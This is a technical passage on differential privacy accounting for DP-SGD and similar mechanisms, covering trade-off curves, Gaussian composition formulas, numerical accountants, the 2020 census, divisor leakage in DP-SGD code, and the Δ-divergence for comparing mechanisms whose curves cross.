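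No general rule improves on the product, because the attacker's curve is exactly the product when the steps ignore each other's outputs and the same two datasets give the lowest curve at every step. The worst pair of datasets that Lebeda and colleagues found for one step stays the same throughout a run, so the product is exact for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient. Someone who sees only the final weights may learn less. The curve also covers the optimiser Adam, which computes its running averages from the same noisy gradients (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*).

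For Gaussian noise without sampling, the product has a simple form. Let step t have the curve of N(0, 1) against N(μ_t, 1), and write m for the vector (μ₁, …, μ_T). The attacker sees a vector y drawn from N(0, I) or from N(m, I), and the log-likelihood ratio is

$$m\cdot y-\tfrac12\|m\|^2 .$$

This depends on y only through its component along m, which is N(0, 1) in the first case and N(‖m‖, 1) in the second. The run therefore has the curve G_μ with

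$$\mu=\|m\|=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_T^2}.$$

A hundred noisy answers from the clinic at σ = 1 give μ = 10, which lets the attacker get both error rates below one in a million. A full-batch training run of 10,000 steps at σ = 100 gives μ = 1, the same as a single answer at σ = 1.

Combining privacy budgets gives much looser bounds. Each of those 10,000 steps satisfies ε = 0.0488 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Adding up the budgets gives ε = 488 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The "advanced composition" rule, which makes ε grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps when ε is small, still gives about 48 at twice that δ. The true value at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 4.4. If the steps have different budgets, finding the best combined budget is #P-complete, which computer scientists regard as harder than NP.

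Sampling without noise gives poor privacy under composition. If a curator publishes each row with probability q, the trade-off curve is (1 − q)(1 − α) for one release and (1 − q)^T(1 − α) after T releases. At q = 0.01, each person has a 63 percent chance of having their row published at least once in a hundred releases. Repeated sampling in a training run is safe only because of the added noise.

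### Why many weak steps look Gaussian

The privacy loss of a step is the log-likelihood ratio of its output. Likelihood ratios of independent draws multiply, so the loss of a long run is the sum of the losses of its steps. These are many small random variables, so the central limit theorem suggests that their sum is close to normal.

To see which normal distribution it approaches, take one DP-SGD step and write W = Q(y)/P(y) − 1, where P is the distribution of the output without the target and Q its distribution when the batch includes the target. The step's loss is

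$$L=\log(1+qW)\approx qW-\tfrac12q^2W^2 .$$

Under P, W has mean zero, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence between the shifted and unshifted noise, e^{1/σ²} − 1. Let v = q²(e^{1/σ²} − 1). For small q, the loss has a mean of about −v/2 when the record is absent and +v/2 when it is present, and its variance is about v in both cases. Over T steps, the total loss is approximately N(−Tv/2, Tv) when the record is absent and N(Tv/2, Tv) when it is present. These are exactly the loss distributions for telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) when μ² = Tv.

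Dong and colleagues state general conditions under which the composition of symmetric curves approaches a Gaussian curve. As the number of steps grows, the sum of the steps' KL divergences must converge to a constant K and the sum of their mean squared losses to a constant s². The largest single KL divergence and the sum of the mean cubed absolute losses must both go to zero. The limit is then G_{2K/s}. For DP-SGD, K is μ²/2 and s is μ, which gives G_μ again. The conditions mean that no step, and no rare outcome of a step, may account for a noticeable share of the total. They rule out the row-publishing curator, whose loss is infinite whenever the target's row appears.

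Convergence can be fast. For example, suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions by randomised response with ε = 1/√10 each. The attacker's curve comes from two binomial distributions with success probabilities 0.42 and 0.58. Dong and colleagues found that it differs from the curve for μ = 1 by less than 0.013 at every false positive rate.

### Two formulas for DP-SGD

If batches are drawn independently and q√T tends to a constant as T grows, the argument above gives the formula that Bu and colleagues derived:

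$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)} .$$

The earlier paper by Dong and colleagues has a different one:

$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{2\Big[e^{1/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\big(\tfrac{3}{2\sigma}\big)+3\,\Phi\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma}\big)-2\Big]} .$$

When q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and σ = 1, we have q√T = 1. The first formula gives μ = √1.718 = 1.31, and the second gives μ = √2.925 = 1.71. The largest advantage is 49 percent under the first formula and 61 percent under the second. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the true positive rate is 15 percent under the first and 27 percent under the second.

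The gap arises because the analyses combine the two directions of the test, which sampling makes unequal, at different points. Dong and colleagues first replace each step's curve with the symmetric C_q(f) and then multiply 10,000 copies of it. This lets the attacker gather strong evidence of both presence and absence at every step, which no actual pair of datasets allows. Bu and colleagues multiply the one-directional curves f_q and combine the directions at the end. The limit G_μ is already symmetric, so combining them then doesn't weaken the bound.

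The chi-squared divergence, which averages (Q/P − 1)², gives a bound on the gap. At σ = 1, outputs with Q > P contribute 1.462 of the total of 1.718, and the rest contribute 0.256. The symmetrised formula replaces the smaller part with a second copy of the larger one, which raises the total to 2.925. The larger part cannot exceed the original total, so the total at most doubles, and the symmetrised μ is at most √2 times the unsymmetrised one. The ratio of the two μ values is 1.09 at σ = 4, 1.30 at σ = 1 and 1.41 at σ = 0.5.

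The formulas also describe different algorithms. Dong and colleagues analyse fixed-size batches and neighbouring datasets that differ by replacing one record, and they measure σ relative to a sensitivity of 2C. Anyone using either formula needs to check how the code draws its batches.

### Where the limit formula fails

A limit theorem describes what happens as T goes to infinity. For a finite run, the formula's μ may be too high or too low, but a privacy guarantee must not understate the privacy loss.

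Gopi and colleagues show that the formula can significantly understate ε, using q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. For a run of 1,000 steps with these settings, the formula gives μ = 0.061, which means ε = 0.27. Suppose an attacker says "used" if the noisy sum in any step lies more than 6.13 standard deviations above its centre in the target's direction. The false positive rate is 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the true positive rate is 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. By the (ε, δ) inequality, the run therefore violates any ε below 0.68 at δ = 10⁻⁷, which is more than twice the formula's value.

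With these settings, a record enters only one batch on average over the whole run. A sum dominated by one rare event has a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and a budget at δ = 10⁻⁷ depends entirely on the tail. The formula is much more accurate for a run described by Gomez and colleagues, with q = 0.33, σ = 9.4 and T = 2,000, where a record enters about 660 batches, each with heavy noise added. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the formula gives μ = 1.57 and a true positive rate of 62 percent, compared with 61 percent on the numerically computed curve.

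Dong and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for finite runs. It guarantees that the true curve lies above G_μ(α + γ) − γ, where μ and the error term γ are computed from integrals over one step. In the example with q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and σ = 1, μ is 1.67 and γ is 0.028 for the symmetrised curve. An error of 0.028 barely matters at a false positive rate of 50 percent. But at a false positive rate of zero, the guarantee allows a true positive rate of 43 percent, which makes it useless against an attacker who wants to be certain.

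This matters when reading the comparisons in Bu and colleagues, who set the limit formula against the moments accountant, the Rényi-based method that Abadi and colleagues introduced. Their experiments train image classifiers on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| σ | Passes through the data | Test accuracy | μ from the limit formula | ε from the limit formula | ε from the moments accountant |
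|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 95.0% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 1.1 | 60 | 96.6% | 0.57 | 2.32 | 3.01 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 97.0% | 1.13 | 5.07 | 7.10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 98.0% | 4.78 | 31.12 | 32.40 |

Bu and colleagues present the smaller ε as the result of a tighter analysis. Part of the difference is a real gain, since the moments accountant overstates the loss, but part may be error in the limit formula. They report that, for the model with 96.6 percent accuracy, their method guarantees that an attacker's two error rates add up to at least 77.6 percent, while the moments accountant guarantees only 9.4 percent. Most of that contrast comes from reducing the moments accountant's result to a single budget, since the limit formula's own budget, ε = 2.32, would guarantee a sum of only 18 percent.

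### Numerical accountants

An accountant is a program that works out the privacy loss of a training run. Modern accountants, such as the one by Gopi and colleagues, directly compute the distribution of the loss summed over all steps instead of using the normal approximation.

1. Take the distribution of one step's privacy loss when the record is present. For DP-SGD it has a closed form that depends only on q and σ.
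2. Cut off the extreme tails and round the loss to a grid of evenly spaced values.
3. Apply the fast Fourier transform. Adding independent variables convolves their distributions, and the transform turns convolution into multiplication. For T identical steps, one transform, one T-th power and one inverse transform give the distribution of the sum.
4. Read off the profile, δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^{ε−Y})], where Y is the summed loss.
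5. Widen the answer by the largest error that the rounding and the cut-off could have caused.

The last step is to account for rounding error, so that the result is a guarantee. The simplest safe approach is to round every loss up, because a larger loss always means less privacy. But 10,000 rounding errors of the same sign add up, so keeping the total error in ε below 0.1 would take a grid spacing of 0.00001. Gopi and colleagues instead round to the nearest grid point and shift the result to keep its mean exact. The errors then have mean zero and largely cancel, so the total error grows like √T instead of T. By their theorem, a spacing of about 0.0003 is enough for the same accuracy. They add the remaining error to ε and δ for an upper bound, subtract it for a lower bound, and find that the two bounds nearly coincide. A program has to do this for both directions of the test and keep the worse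 profile at the end.

*Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extends the Fourier approach to runs whose steps differ, for instance because the noise changes during training. *Edgeworth Accountant* (2022) keeps the normal approximation but adds correction terms and bounds the remaining error, so its running time doesn't grow with the number of steps when they are identical. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes saddle-point accountants, which reweight the loss distribution towards the tail that matters before applying the central limit theorem.

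A saddle-point calculation for the example with q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and σ = 1 puts the other methods in order:

| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Limit formula, directions combined at the end | 6.0 |
| Saddle-point calculation | 6.2 |
| Rényi bounds with the standard conversion | 7.4 |
| Limit formula, each step symmetrised | 8.3 |

The one-directional formula is too optimistic here, but only by about 3 percent, because a record enters 100 batches. The Rényi bounds are too conservative by nearly 20 percent. In Gopi and colleagues' example, the Rényi method also gives a value above the true one, and the limit formula gives one below it. Gomez and colleagues safely convert the computed curve to a single number by searching for the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies nowhere above it.

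### A run with noise only: the 2020 census

The 2020 US census was a large release that used noise without sampling. If the Census Bureau had used ordinary Gaussian noise, the root of the summed squares would have given the exact curve. But counts of people are whole numbers, so the Bureau drew its noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution. This distribution gives each integer a probability proportional to the Gaussian density there. A sum of discrete Gaussian variables with different variances is not itself a discrete Gaussian, so the formula no longer applies.

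Su, Su and Wang (2026) computed the exact curve for the census's Demographic and Housing Characteristics File in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*. The file covers eight geographic levels, from the whole country down to single blocks, with ten sets of counts at each, so each person's block contributes to 80 noisy releases.

The Bureau had used zero-concentrated differential privacy, which requires the Rényi divergence at every order s to be at most ρs. The values of ρ add up over the releases, to a total of 4.9622. Converting such a bound into an (ε, δ) budget overstates the privacy loss, for the reasons given earlier, so the Bureau added more noise than its budget required. Su and colleagues found that it could have cut the noise variance by 15.08 to 24.82 percent with the same privacy guarantee. That would have reduced the typical error in a count by about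 8 to 13 percent.

The calculation was difficult because the Bureau's δ was so small that errors had to stay below 10⁻²⁵ or even 10⁻³⁵. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 digits, and the program by Gopi and colleagues accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰. Su and colleagues worked with the Fourier transform of the loss distribution and proved that they needed to evaluate it at only 203 points instead of a million or more. Each of the 946 ways of dividing the budget took half an hour of processor time, compared with about 1,000 hours for the previous method.

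Exact accounting makes the counts more accurate for a given budget, but this budget was already large. For ordinary Gaussian noise, ρ equals μ²/2, so ρ = 4.9622 would correspond to μ = 3.15, which is above the level at which Dong and colleagues see almost no privacy left.

### Does dividing by the batch size leak?

All of these calculations treat a DP-SGD step as a noisy sum of clipped gradients. The algorithm then divides the sum by a batch size, and the standard analysis ignores the division because processing a private output cannot weaken its guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues against ignoring the division because the divisor can depend on whether the target is in the dataset.

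Suppose the code computes the divisor as Nq from the actual number of records N. Each coordinate of the output then has noise with standard deviation σC/(Nq) without the target and σC/((N + 1)q) with it. The difference is far too small to see in one coordinate, but a neural network has many. An attacker who also knows which records were in the batch can pool all n coordinates to estimate the scale of the noise, and for large n this is like telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with

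$$\mu\approx\frac{\sqrt{2n}}{N+1}.$$

Wang and colleagues examine a network with 1,485,217 weights trained on the 60,000 MNIST images. For that network, μ is about 0.029 per step and reaches 2.9 over 10,000 steps. The standard analysis allows only 1.31 for the whole run at q = 0.01 and σ = 1. More noise would not help, because σ cancels out of the comparison.

A related problem is that the algorithm printed in Bu and colleagues divides by the number of records actually drawn, so the scale of the noise reveals the batch size, which the sampling formula assumes outsiders cannot see. This weakens privacy only slightly for large datasets. With 60,000 records and q = 0.01, the batch size has a standard deviation of about 24, and knowing the sizes of all 10,000 batches would give an attacker only μ ≈ 0.04. Wang and colleagues likewise find that their bound for this variant stays close to the standard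 guarantee on the full MNIST data.

In the third case, recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, divide by Nq rounded down. With N = 60,000 and q = 0.01, the divisor is 600 whether or not one more record is present. By Wang and colleagues' theorem, the standard guarantee then holds, because the division is the same on both datasets. But at N = 60,099, an extra record raises the divisor from 600 to 601, and for the same network μ is 2.9 in a single step. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the guarantee fails even though this happens at only one dataset size in a hundred.

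The objection therefore holds for code whose divisor depends on who is in the dataset, but not when the trainer fixes the divisor in advance. Anyone who knows a fixed divisor can multiply the output by it and recover the noisy sum, so the division reveals nothing more. The version of DP-SGD described at the start, which divides by a chosen constant L, keeps its guarantee if L stays the same when a record is added. Fixing the divisor also doesn't reduce accuracy, since it only rescales the learning rate.

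Wang and colleagues' experiments support a narrower conclusion than their theory. They attacked single training steps on datasets of two to five records, because their test is too slow for larger ones. In all four published methods they tried, they found more leakage than the standard guarantee allows. For three of the four, they replaced the library version used in the released code with one that matched the papers' descriptions. Their theoretical guarantees also assume that the attacker knows the batch. A real attacker doesn't know it when q is below 1, so a weaker guarantee in their analysis doesn't by itself prove that a real run leaks more. When q = 1, the batch is the whole dataset, and the violation they derive is exact.

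## Comparing two mechanisms whose curves cross

Anyone choosing between two private training runs can now compute a trade-off curve for each. If one curve lies on or above the other at every false positive rate, its run is more private. Usually, though, the curves cross, and they nearly always do when the two runs have the same published ε and δ.

### Dominance

Suppose mechanisms M and M̃ have trade-off curves f and f̃, and f̃ is never below f. By Blackwell's theorem, an attacker can use random processing to turn an output from M's worst-case pair of distributions into one from M̃'s, then run any attack designed for M̃. So M̃ is at least as private as M, whatever the attacker's goal or prior beliefs. Statisticians say that M Blackwell dominates M̃, where "dominates" refers to information, so the dominating mechanism is the less private one.

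Kaissis and colleagues list three equivalent ways to check for dominance: M's trade-off curve is nowhere above M̃'s, its privacy profile δ(ε) is nowhere below M̃'s, or an attacker's smallest total error R(π) against M is nowhere above the error against M̃. Comparing Rényi divergences is not enough to establish dominance, as the earlier comparison of randomised response with Gaussian noise showed.

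With a Gaussian mechanism, the attacker sees a draw y from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1). For any positive μ̃ smaller than μ, multiplying y by c = μ̃/μ and adding fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1 − c² gives a draw from N(0, 1) or N(μ̃, 1), respectively. The mechanism with the larger μ therefore always dominates, so comparing two Gaussian mechanisms only requires comparing their values of μ.

Comparing ε values can rank mechanisms incorrectly when the values are reported at different δ. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, Kulynych compares two Gaussian mechanisms, one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and the other with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The one with ε = 8 is more private, with μ = 1.26 compared with 1.31 for the other.

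*Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) notes that dominance is in general only a partial order, because some pairs of trade-off curves are not comparable. A curator who needs one guarantee that holds whichever of two mechanisms is used can still take the highest convex curve that lies on or below both trade-off curves. This is the strongest privacy guarantee that covers both mechanisms, but it doesn't help the curator choose between them.

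### Why equal budgets lead to crossing curves

If a mechanism's smallest δ at some ε is δ(ε), its trade-off curve lies on or above the line 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α and touches it. Two mechanisms with the same δ at the same ε therefore have curves that touch the same line. If they touch it at different points, each curve is below the other at its own touching point, so the curves must cross somewhere in between. They can avoid crossing only if they touch the line at the same point, which would be a coincidence for curves of different shapes.

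For example, the clinic could publish its count with noise at σ = 1, or it could include each patient with probability one half and publish the sample's count with noise at σ = 0.634. For both, the smallest δ at ε = 1 is 0.127. The table gives the best attacker's true positive rate against each.

| False positive rate | Everyone counted, σ = 1 | Half sampled, σ = 0.634 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00055 | 0.0018 |
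| 10⁻³ | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | 0.260 | 0.262 |
| 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.721 |
| Largest advantage | 0.383 | 0.285 |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 5.3 percent, and the sampled count protects members less than the other mechanism below that rate and more above it. At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the sampled count exposes more than three times as many members. Above the crossing, the attacker's largest advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) is about ten percentage points lower with the sampled count.

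The crossing point depends on the ε at which the two mechanisms are matched. The earlier one-step example matched a sampled step and a noise-only step on advantage, which is δ at ε = 0, and the sampled step gave weaker privacy up to a false positive rate of 40 percent. Matching at ε = 1 moves the crossing to 5.3 percent here. A larger ε gives a steeper line that touches the curves further to the left, so the crossing also moves left. Sampling with light noise usually gives the attacker no evidence and occasionally gives strong evidence. If a budget at large ε limits strong evidence equally in both mechanisms, the sampled one leaks less everywhere else.

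### The smallest shift that restores a ranking

When curves cross, Kaissis and colleagues ask how far one would have to move a curve to make them comparable. Shift M's curve to the left and down by the same amount κ until it is nowhere above M̃'s. The smallest κ that achieves this is the Δ-divergence of M to M̃:

$$\Delta(M\,\|\,\tilde M)=\inf\{\kappa\ge 0:\ f(\alpha+\kappa)-\kappa\le\tilde f(\alpha)\ \text{for all }\alpha\},$$

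where f counts as zero beyond α = 1. If the divergence is zero, M dominates M̃ and choosing M̃ costs no privacy at all. If it is positive, M̃ is worse than M for some attackers, and the divergence measures by how much.

The same number has a second meaning in terms of attackers with prior beliefs. Recall that R(π), an attacker's smallest total error at prior π, is the minimum of (1 − π)α + πf(α) over α. Shifting the curve left by κ lowers the first term by (1 − π)κ, and shifting it down lowers the second by πκ. The total falls by exactly κ for every π. The shifted curve is then nowhere above f̃ when R(π) − κ is nowhere above R̃(π), so

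$$\Delta(M\,\|\,\tilde M)=\max_\pi\big[R(\pi)-\tilde R(\pi)\big].$$

This is the most that switching from M to M̃ can reduce any attacker's error. Kaissis and colleagues call it the worst-case regret of choosing M̃.

(They describe π as the prior probability of membership but multiply the false positive rate by it, which makes it the probability of non-membership. Gomez and colleagues label it correctly in an appendix. The swap is harmless for symmetric curves, because R(π) and R(1 − π) are then equal.)

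For symmetric curves, the earlier formula R(π) = π(1 − δ(ε)), with π = 1/(1 + e^ε), gives a version that one can often work out by hand:

$$\Delta(M\,\|\,\tilde M)=\max_{\varepsilon\ge 0}\frac{\tilde\delta(\varepsilon)-\delta(\varepsilon)}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

For the two versions of the clinic's count, counting everyone instead of sampling has a regret of 0.049, at ε = 0, while sampling instead of counting everyone has a regret of 0.004, at ε of about 1.5. A curator who wants to minimise the worst regret would sample.

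The larger of the divergences in the two directions, written Δ^↔, is a distance between mechanisms. It is zero only if their curves are identical, and it obeys the triangle inequality. A mechanism's distance from one that reveals nothing is half the attacker's largest advantage against it. Its distance from one that reveals everything is the error rate at which the attacker's two errors are equal. For symmetric curves, these two distances add up to one half, so any divergence lies between 0 and 0.5. The triangle inequality also implies that two mechanisms' advantages differ by at most 2Δ^↔.

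### Laplace noise against Gaussian noise

Kaissis and colleagues apply the measure to Laplace noise with b = 1 and Gaussian noise with σ = 1, both added to a result with sensitivity 1. The regret of choosing Laplace noise instead of Gaussian is 0.005, and the regret of the reverse choice is 0.034.

The privacy profiles show which attacker causes each regret. For an attacker with no initial opinion about whether the record was used, the relevant point is ε = 0, where δ is 0.393 for the Laplace mechanism and 0.383 for the Gaussian. Half the difference is 0.005. For an attacker who starts with a 27 percent belief that the record was used, the relevant point is ε = 1, where δ is 0 for the Laplace mechanism and 0.127 for the Gaussian. Dividing the difference by 1 + e gives 0.034. No output with Laplace noise is strong enough evidence to change this second attacker's best guess, "not used", so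 their error stays at 26.9 percent. Gaussian noise sometimes produces an output that does change it, which lowers the error to 23.5 percent. Gaussian noise is the better choice only against attackers whose prior belief that the record was used is between about 40 and 60 percent.

This result depends on the scales and reverses when the two kinds of noise are equally accurate. Laplace noise with b = 1 is less accurate than the Gaussian noise, but reducing its scale to b = 0.707 gives both a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's advantage is then 51 percent with Laplace noise and 38 percent with Gaussian noise. The regret of choosing Laplace noise rises to 0.062, and the regret of choosing Gaussian noise falls to 0.013.

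Kaissis and colleagues also let the defender specify which priors are plausible, by weighting the difference in errors with a probability density over π. When they compared two sampled Gaussian mechanisms without this weighting, the regret was 0.02 for choosing the first and 0.01 for choosing the second. Under a density concentrated near 0 and 1, which represents attackers who are already fairly sure, the regret was 0 for the first and 0.014 for the second, so the ranking reversed.

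### Training runs that share a budget

So far, the Δ-divergence has mainly been used to compare DP-SGD runs that all satisfy ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Kaissis and colleagues start from a run of 500 steps with sampling rate q = 0.01 and noise multiplier σ = 0.54, so that a record enters about five batches, each with light noise. They then raise q to as much as 0.9 and the number of steps to as many as 1,500, increasing σ to as much as 21 to keep the same privacy budget. The divergence from the starting run grows with σ to about 0.12, nearly a quarter of its range, and depends more on the sampling rate than on the number of steps.

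By the limit formula, the run with q = 0.9, σ = 21 and 1,500 steps has μ = 1.66, which gives an attacker an advantage of 59 percent. The advantages of two mechanisms differ by at most twice Δ^↔, so the advantage against the starting run can be as low as 35 percent. Both runs are reported as ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵, which does not show this possible difference.

The line for ε = 8 touches the curve for μ = 1.66 where the likelihood ratio is e⁸, at a false positive rate of about 8 in a billion. By the touching-line argument, if the two runs' curves cross only once, as they do for the clinic's count, they cross to the left of that point. The run with small batches and light noise is then more private at every false positive rate above about 10⁻⁸. The run with large batches and heavy noise is more private only below that rate, so the heavy noise benefits a member only against an attacker who accepts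 less than one false accusation in a hundred million.

This matters because practitioners often do the opposite, enlarging the batch to fill GPU memory and raising σ until the accountant returns the same ε. Kaissis and colleagues point out that large batches and many steps are currently recommended for accurate private training, and that these settings have the largest excess vulnerability at a fixed privacy budget.

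They also re-examine seven published CIFAR-10 runs with a fixed sampling rate, different noise multipliers σ and the same budget of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The original researchers recommended σ = 3 because it gave the best accuracy. The divergence relative to the run with σ = 2, which had 72.6 percent accuracy, rises steadily with σ. So σ = 3 is more accurate than σ = 2 but somewhat less private, while anything above 3 is both less accurate and less private than σ = 3.

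A difference between curves might not help a real attacker, so Kaissis and colleagues compare it with data reconstruction. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) study an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, knows every record but one and has a shortlist of candidates for that one. They derive an upper bound on the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate and build an attack that nearly reaches it. The attacker's success rate differed noticeably between runs with the same (ε, δ) but different batch sizes and noise.

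Kaissis and colleagues examined a series of these runs, all with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, starting from q = 0.01 and σ = 0.6. As the divergence from the starting run rose from 0 to 0.12, the bound on reconstruction success rose almost linearly, by about 15 percent. An increase is expected from the curves, because with ten equally likely candidates this bound is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10 percent, where heavy noise with large batches protects less.

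The disagreement fades when both runs involve many batches per record, because both curves are then nearly Gaussian and two Gaussian curves never cross. The run with five batches per record is far from this regime. Kaissis and colleagues bound the regret of choosing the run with the smaller limiting μ, and their bound shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps. They tested it on two runs with q = 0.0009, one with σ = 2 and 1.4 million steps and the other with σ = 3 and 3.4 million steps. A record enters more than 1,200 batches in the shorter run. The bound was just under 0.001, and the computed regret was 0.0008.

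### What the Δ-divergence ignores

The Δ-divergence gives very little weight to rare, strong evidence because it divides differences in δ by 1 + e^ε. In the ε = 8 comparison, the small-batch run is worse only for ε above 8, where the two values of δ differ by at most 10⁻⁵. The regret of choosing the small-batch run is therefore at most 10⁻⁵/(1 + e⁸), or about 3 in a billion. This figure is a fair summary for an attacker who cares about total error, but not for the blackmailer who wants to be certain of a few names.

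The curator who publishes each row with probability 1 percent leaves one person in a hundred with no protection, yet this mechanism is only 0.005 away from perfect privacy, the same as the regret of choosing Laplace over Gaussian noise. Weighting the priors barely changes this, because the density that Kaissis and colleagues use for attackers with firm beliefs is never more than 3 and so can at most triple the difference.

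The measure therefore addresses part of the objection to quoting a true positive rate at one "low" false positive rate, because it takes every prior into account and requires no cut-off. But it counts errors in absolute terms, so the ratio of true to false positives at low rates has to be checked separately on the curve.

### When one person's curve depends on other people's choices

Some training methods let each person choose a privacy budget. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) shows that when such a method matches only the (ε, δ) pair, the leakage a person's budget permits can depend on the budgets others choose. The method gives everybody the same noise and adjusts each person's sampling rate to their budget, while keeping the average batch size fixed. If many people choose strict budgets, the method samples them less often. It must then sample everyone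 else more often to fill the batches, and raise the noise so that the looser budgets still hold. This moves people with looser budgets towards large q and large σ, where the same (ε, δ) pair permits more leakage.

Kaiser and colleagues analyzed a typical small training job with 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data. For someone guaranteed ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹², the attacker's largest possible advantage ranged from 15 to 40 percent, depending only on the privacy levels the others had chosen.

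An attacker can exploit this before training starts. In one experiment on a credit-default dataset, the target kept ε = 32 while everyone else's budget fell from 32 to 4. Kaiser and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 targets, which required training 256,000 models, and found that 62 percent of the targets became easier to detect, although each target's own guarantee still held. They chose δ = 10⁻¹², which is much smaller than usual, to make the effect easier to measure, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

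Another way to personalise budgets is to give everyone the same sampling rate and vary each person's clipping bound. A person's curve then depends only on the ratio of the noise to their own clipping bound, so other people's choices do not affect it. In a control experiment, the measured trend was about ten times weaker with this method.

Kaiser and colleagues suggest adding to the contract a cap on the Δ-divergence from a standard run with the same ε and δ. Their example is a cap of 0.05 around a run with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their definition caps the divergence in both directions, so it would also reject a mechanism much more private than the standard one. Capping only the regret of the personalised run would be enough to protect the person. They mention promising a whole trade-off curve as an alternative, but the curve would have to be loose to allow different mechanisms, and they think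 people would find it even harder to interpret than ε and δ.

### Reporting one number

A paper or a regulator may have room for only one number. Gomez and colleagues use the Δ-divergence to judge how much such a summary loses. They propose the conversion mentioned earlier, to the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies nowhere above the computed one. Any point (α, β) with α and β strictly between 0 and 1 lies on exactly one Gaussian curve, the one with

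$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

They compute this for every corner of the accountant's piecewise-linear curve and report the largest value. The Δ-divergence from the computed curve to the Gaussian curve is the regret of reporting μ instead of the whole curve.

Their main example is the run with σ = 9.4 and 2,000 steps, where the limit formula did well earlier. That run trained a 40-layer network to 81.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a nominal ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The fitted value is μ = 1.57, with a regret of 0.1 percent. (A table in the same paper lists μ = 1.3 for this run, but the limit formula also gives 1.57.) Reporting a single (ε, δ) pair instead has a regret of 21.7 percent.

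Someone who knew only the (ε, δ) pair would have to allow for an attacker who identifies 99.95 percent of members at a false positive rate of 10 percent, when the actual limit is 61 percent. At that false positive rate, a pair with ε around 7.5 guarantees little more than a miss rate of 0.9e^−ε, or one member in 2,000. The regret of 21.7 percent is nearly all the error that an undecided attacker still makes against this run, so the pair guarantees almost nothing against that attacker.

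For comparison, describing Laplace noise with b = 1 as "ε = 1" has a regret of 3.4 percent, and hardly anyone objects to that. A single μ describes this training run far better than a single ε describes Laplace noise, the mechanism people associate with ε.

Gomez and colleagues recommend treating μ as a complete description if the regret is below 0.01. At that threshold, μ overstates the attacker's advantage by at most two percentage points. From a sweep over runs with 400, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, they derive the rule of thumb that DP-SGD with σ ≥ 2 and at least 400 steps keeps the regret below 0.01. The rule isn't a theorem, and it assumes independent draws and neighbours that differ by an added or removed record. A μ of 2.70 also describes the 2020 census algorithm well.

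Reporting μ with a regret gives two numbers, as ε and δ do, but a reader can compare the values of μ from any two papers without matching the regrets. This is because the reported μ is an upper limit on the leakage whether the fit is good or bad. Two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ, because allowing a larger δ can lower the reported ε. If the fit is bad, comparing values of μ may be unfair to the mechanism with the worse fit.

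### When μ is a poor summary

The fit is good when every part of the curve gives nearly the same μ, which isn't the case for a single sampled step. With q = 0.1 and σ = 1, μ is 0.085 at a false positive rate of 50 percent, 0.23 at 1 percent and 0.43 at 10⁻⁵. As the false positive rate goes to zero, μ approaches 1, its value for the noise without sampling. An output far enough into the tail is so much more likely if the record was sampled that the sampling rate no longer makes a difference.

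The same thing happens over a whole run. The smallest μ that holds at every false positive rate is √T/σ, the same as if the run had used full batches. For the CIFAR-10 run, that would be 4.76. The fitted 1.57 is still the useful number, because it fails only at false positive rates thousands of orders of magnitude below anything an attacker could use, and an accountant cuts off the tails long before reaching them. Strictly speaking, a fitted μ for sampled training comes with a tiny unstated δ.

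In short or lightly sampled runs, the drift reaches rates that matter. In one such run, Gopi and colleagues' example, a record enters one batch on average. A Gaussian curve that permits the attack described earlier on this run must have μ of at least 0.155, and so an advantage of at least 6.2 percent. The run's actual advantage is at most 3.1 percent, because it cannot exceed half the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The regret is at least half the difference, about 1.5 percent, so the run fails the test.

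Other mechanisms fail for different reasons, and Gomez and colleagues go through several:

- If all that is known is a pure ε, the valid conversion is μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^ε)). For ε = 1 this is 1.23, and for randomised response the regret is 0.058. At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵ it allows about 45 times as many true positives as the pure guarantee does.
- If all that is known is one pair with δ > 0, no finite μ is valid, because the mechanism might reveal a record outright with probability δ. The same holds for mechanisms that really do this, such as the curator who publishes random rows.
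- For some common building blocks, such as "report noisy max", which releases only the name of the option with the highest noisy score, nobody has a general formula for the trade-off curve.

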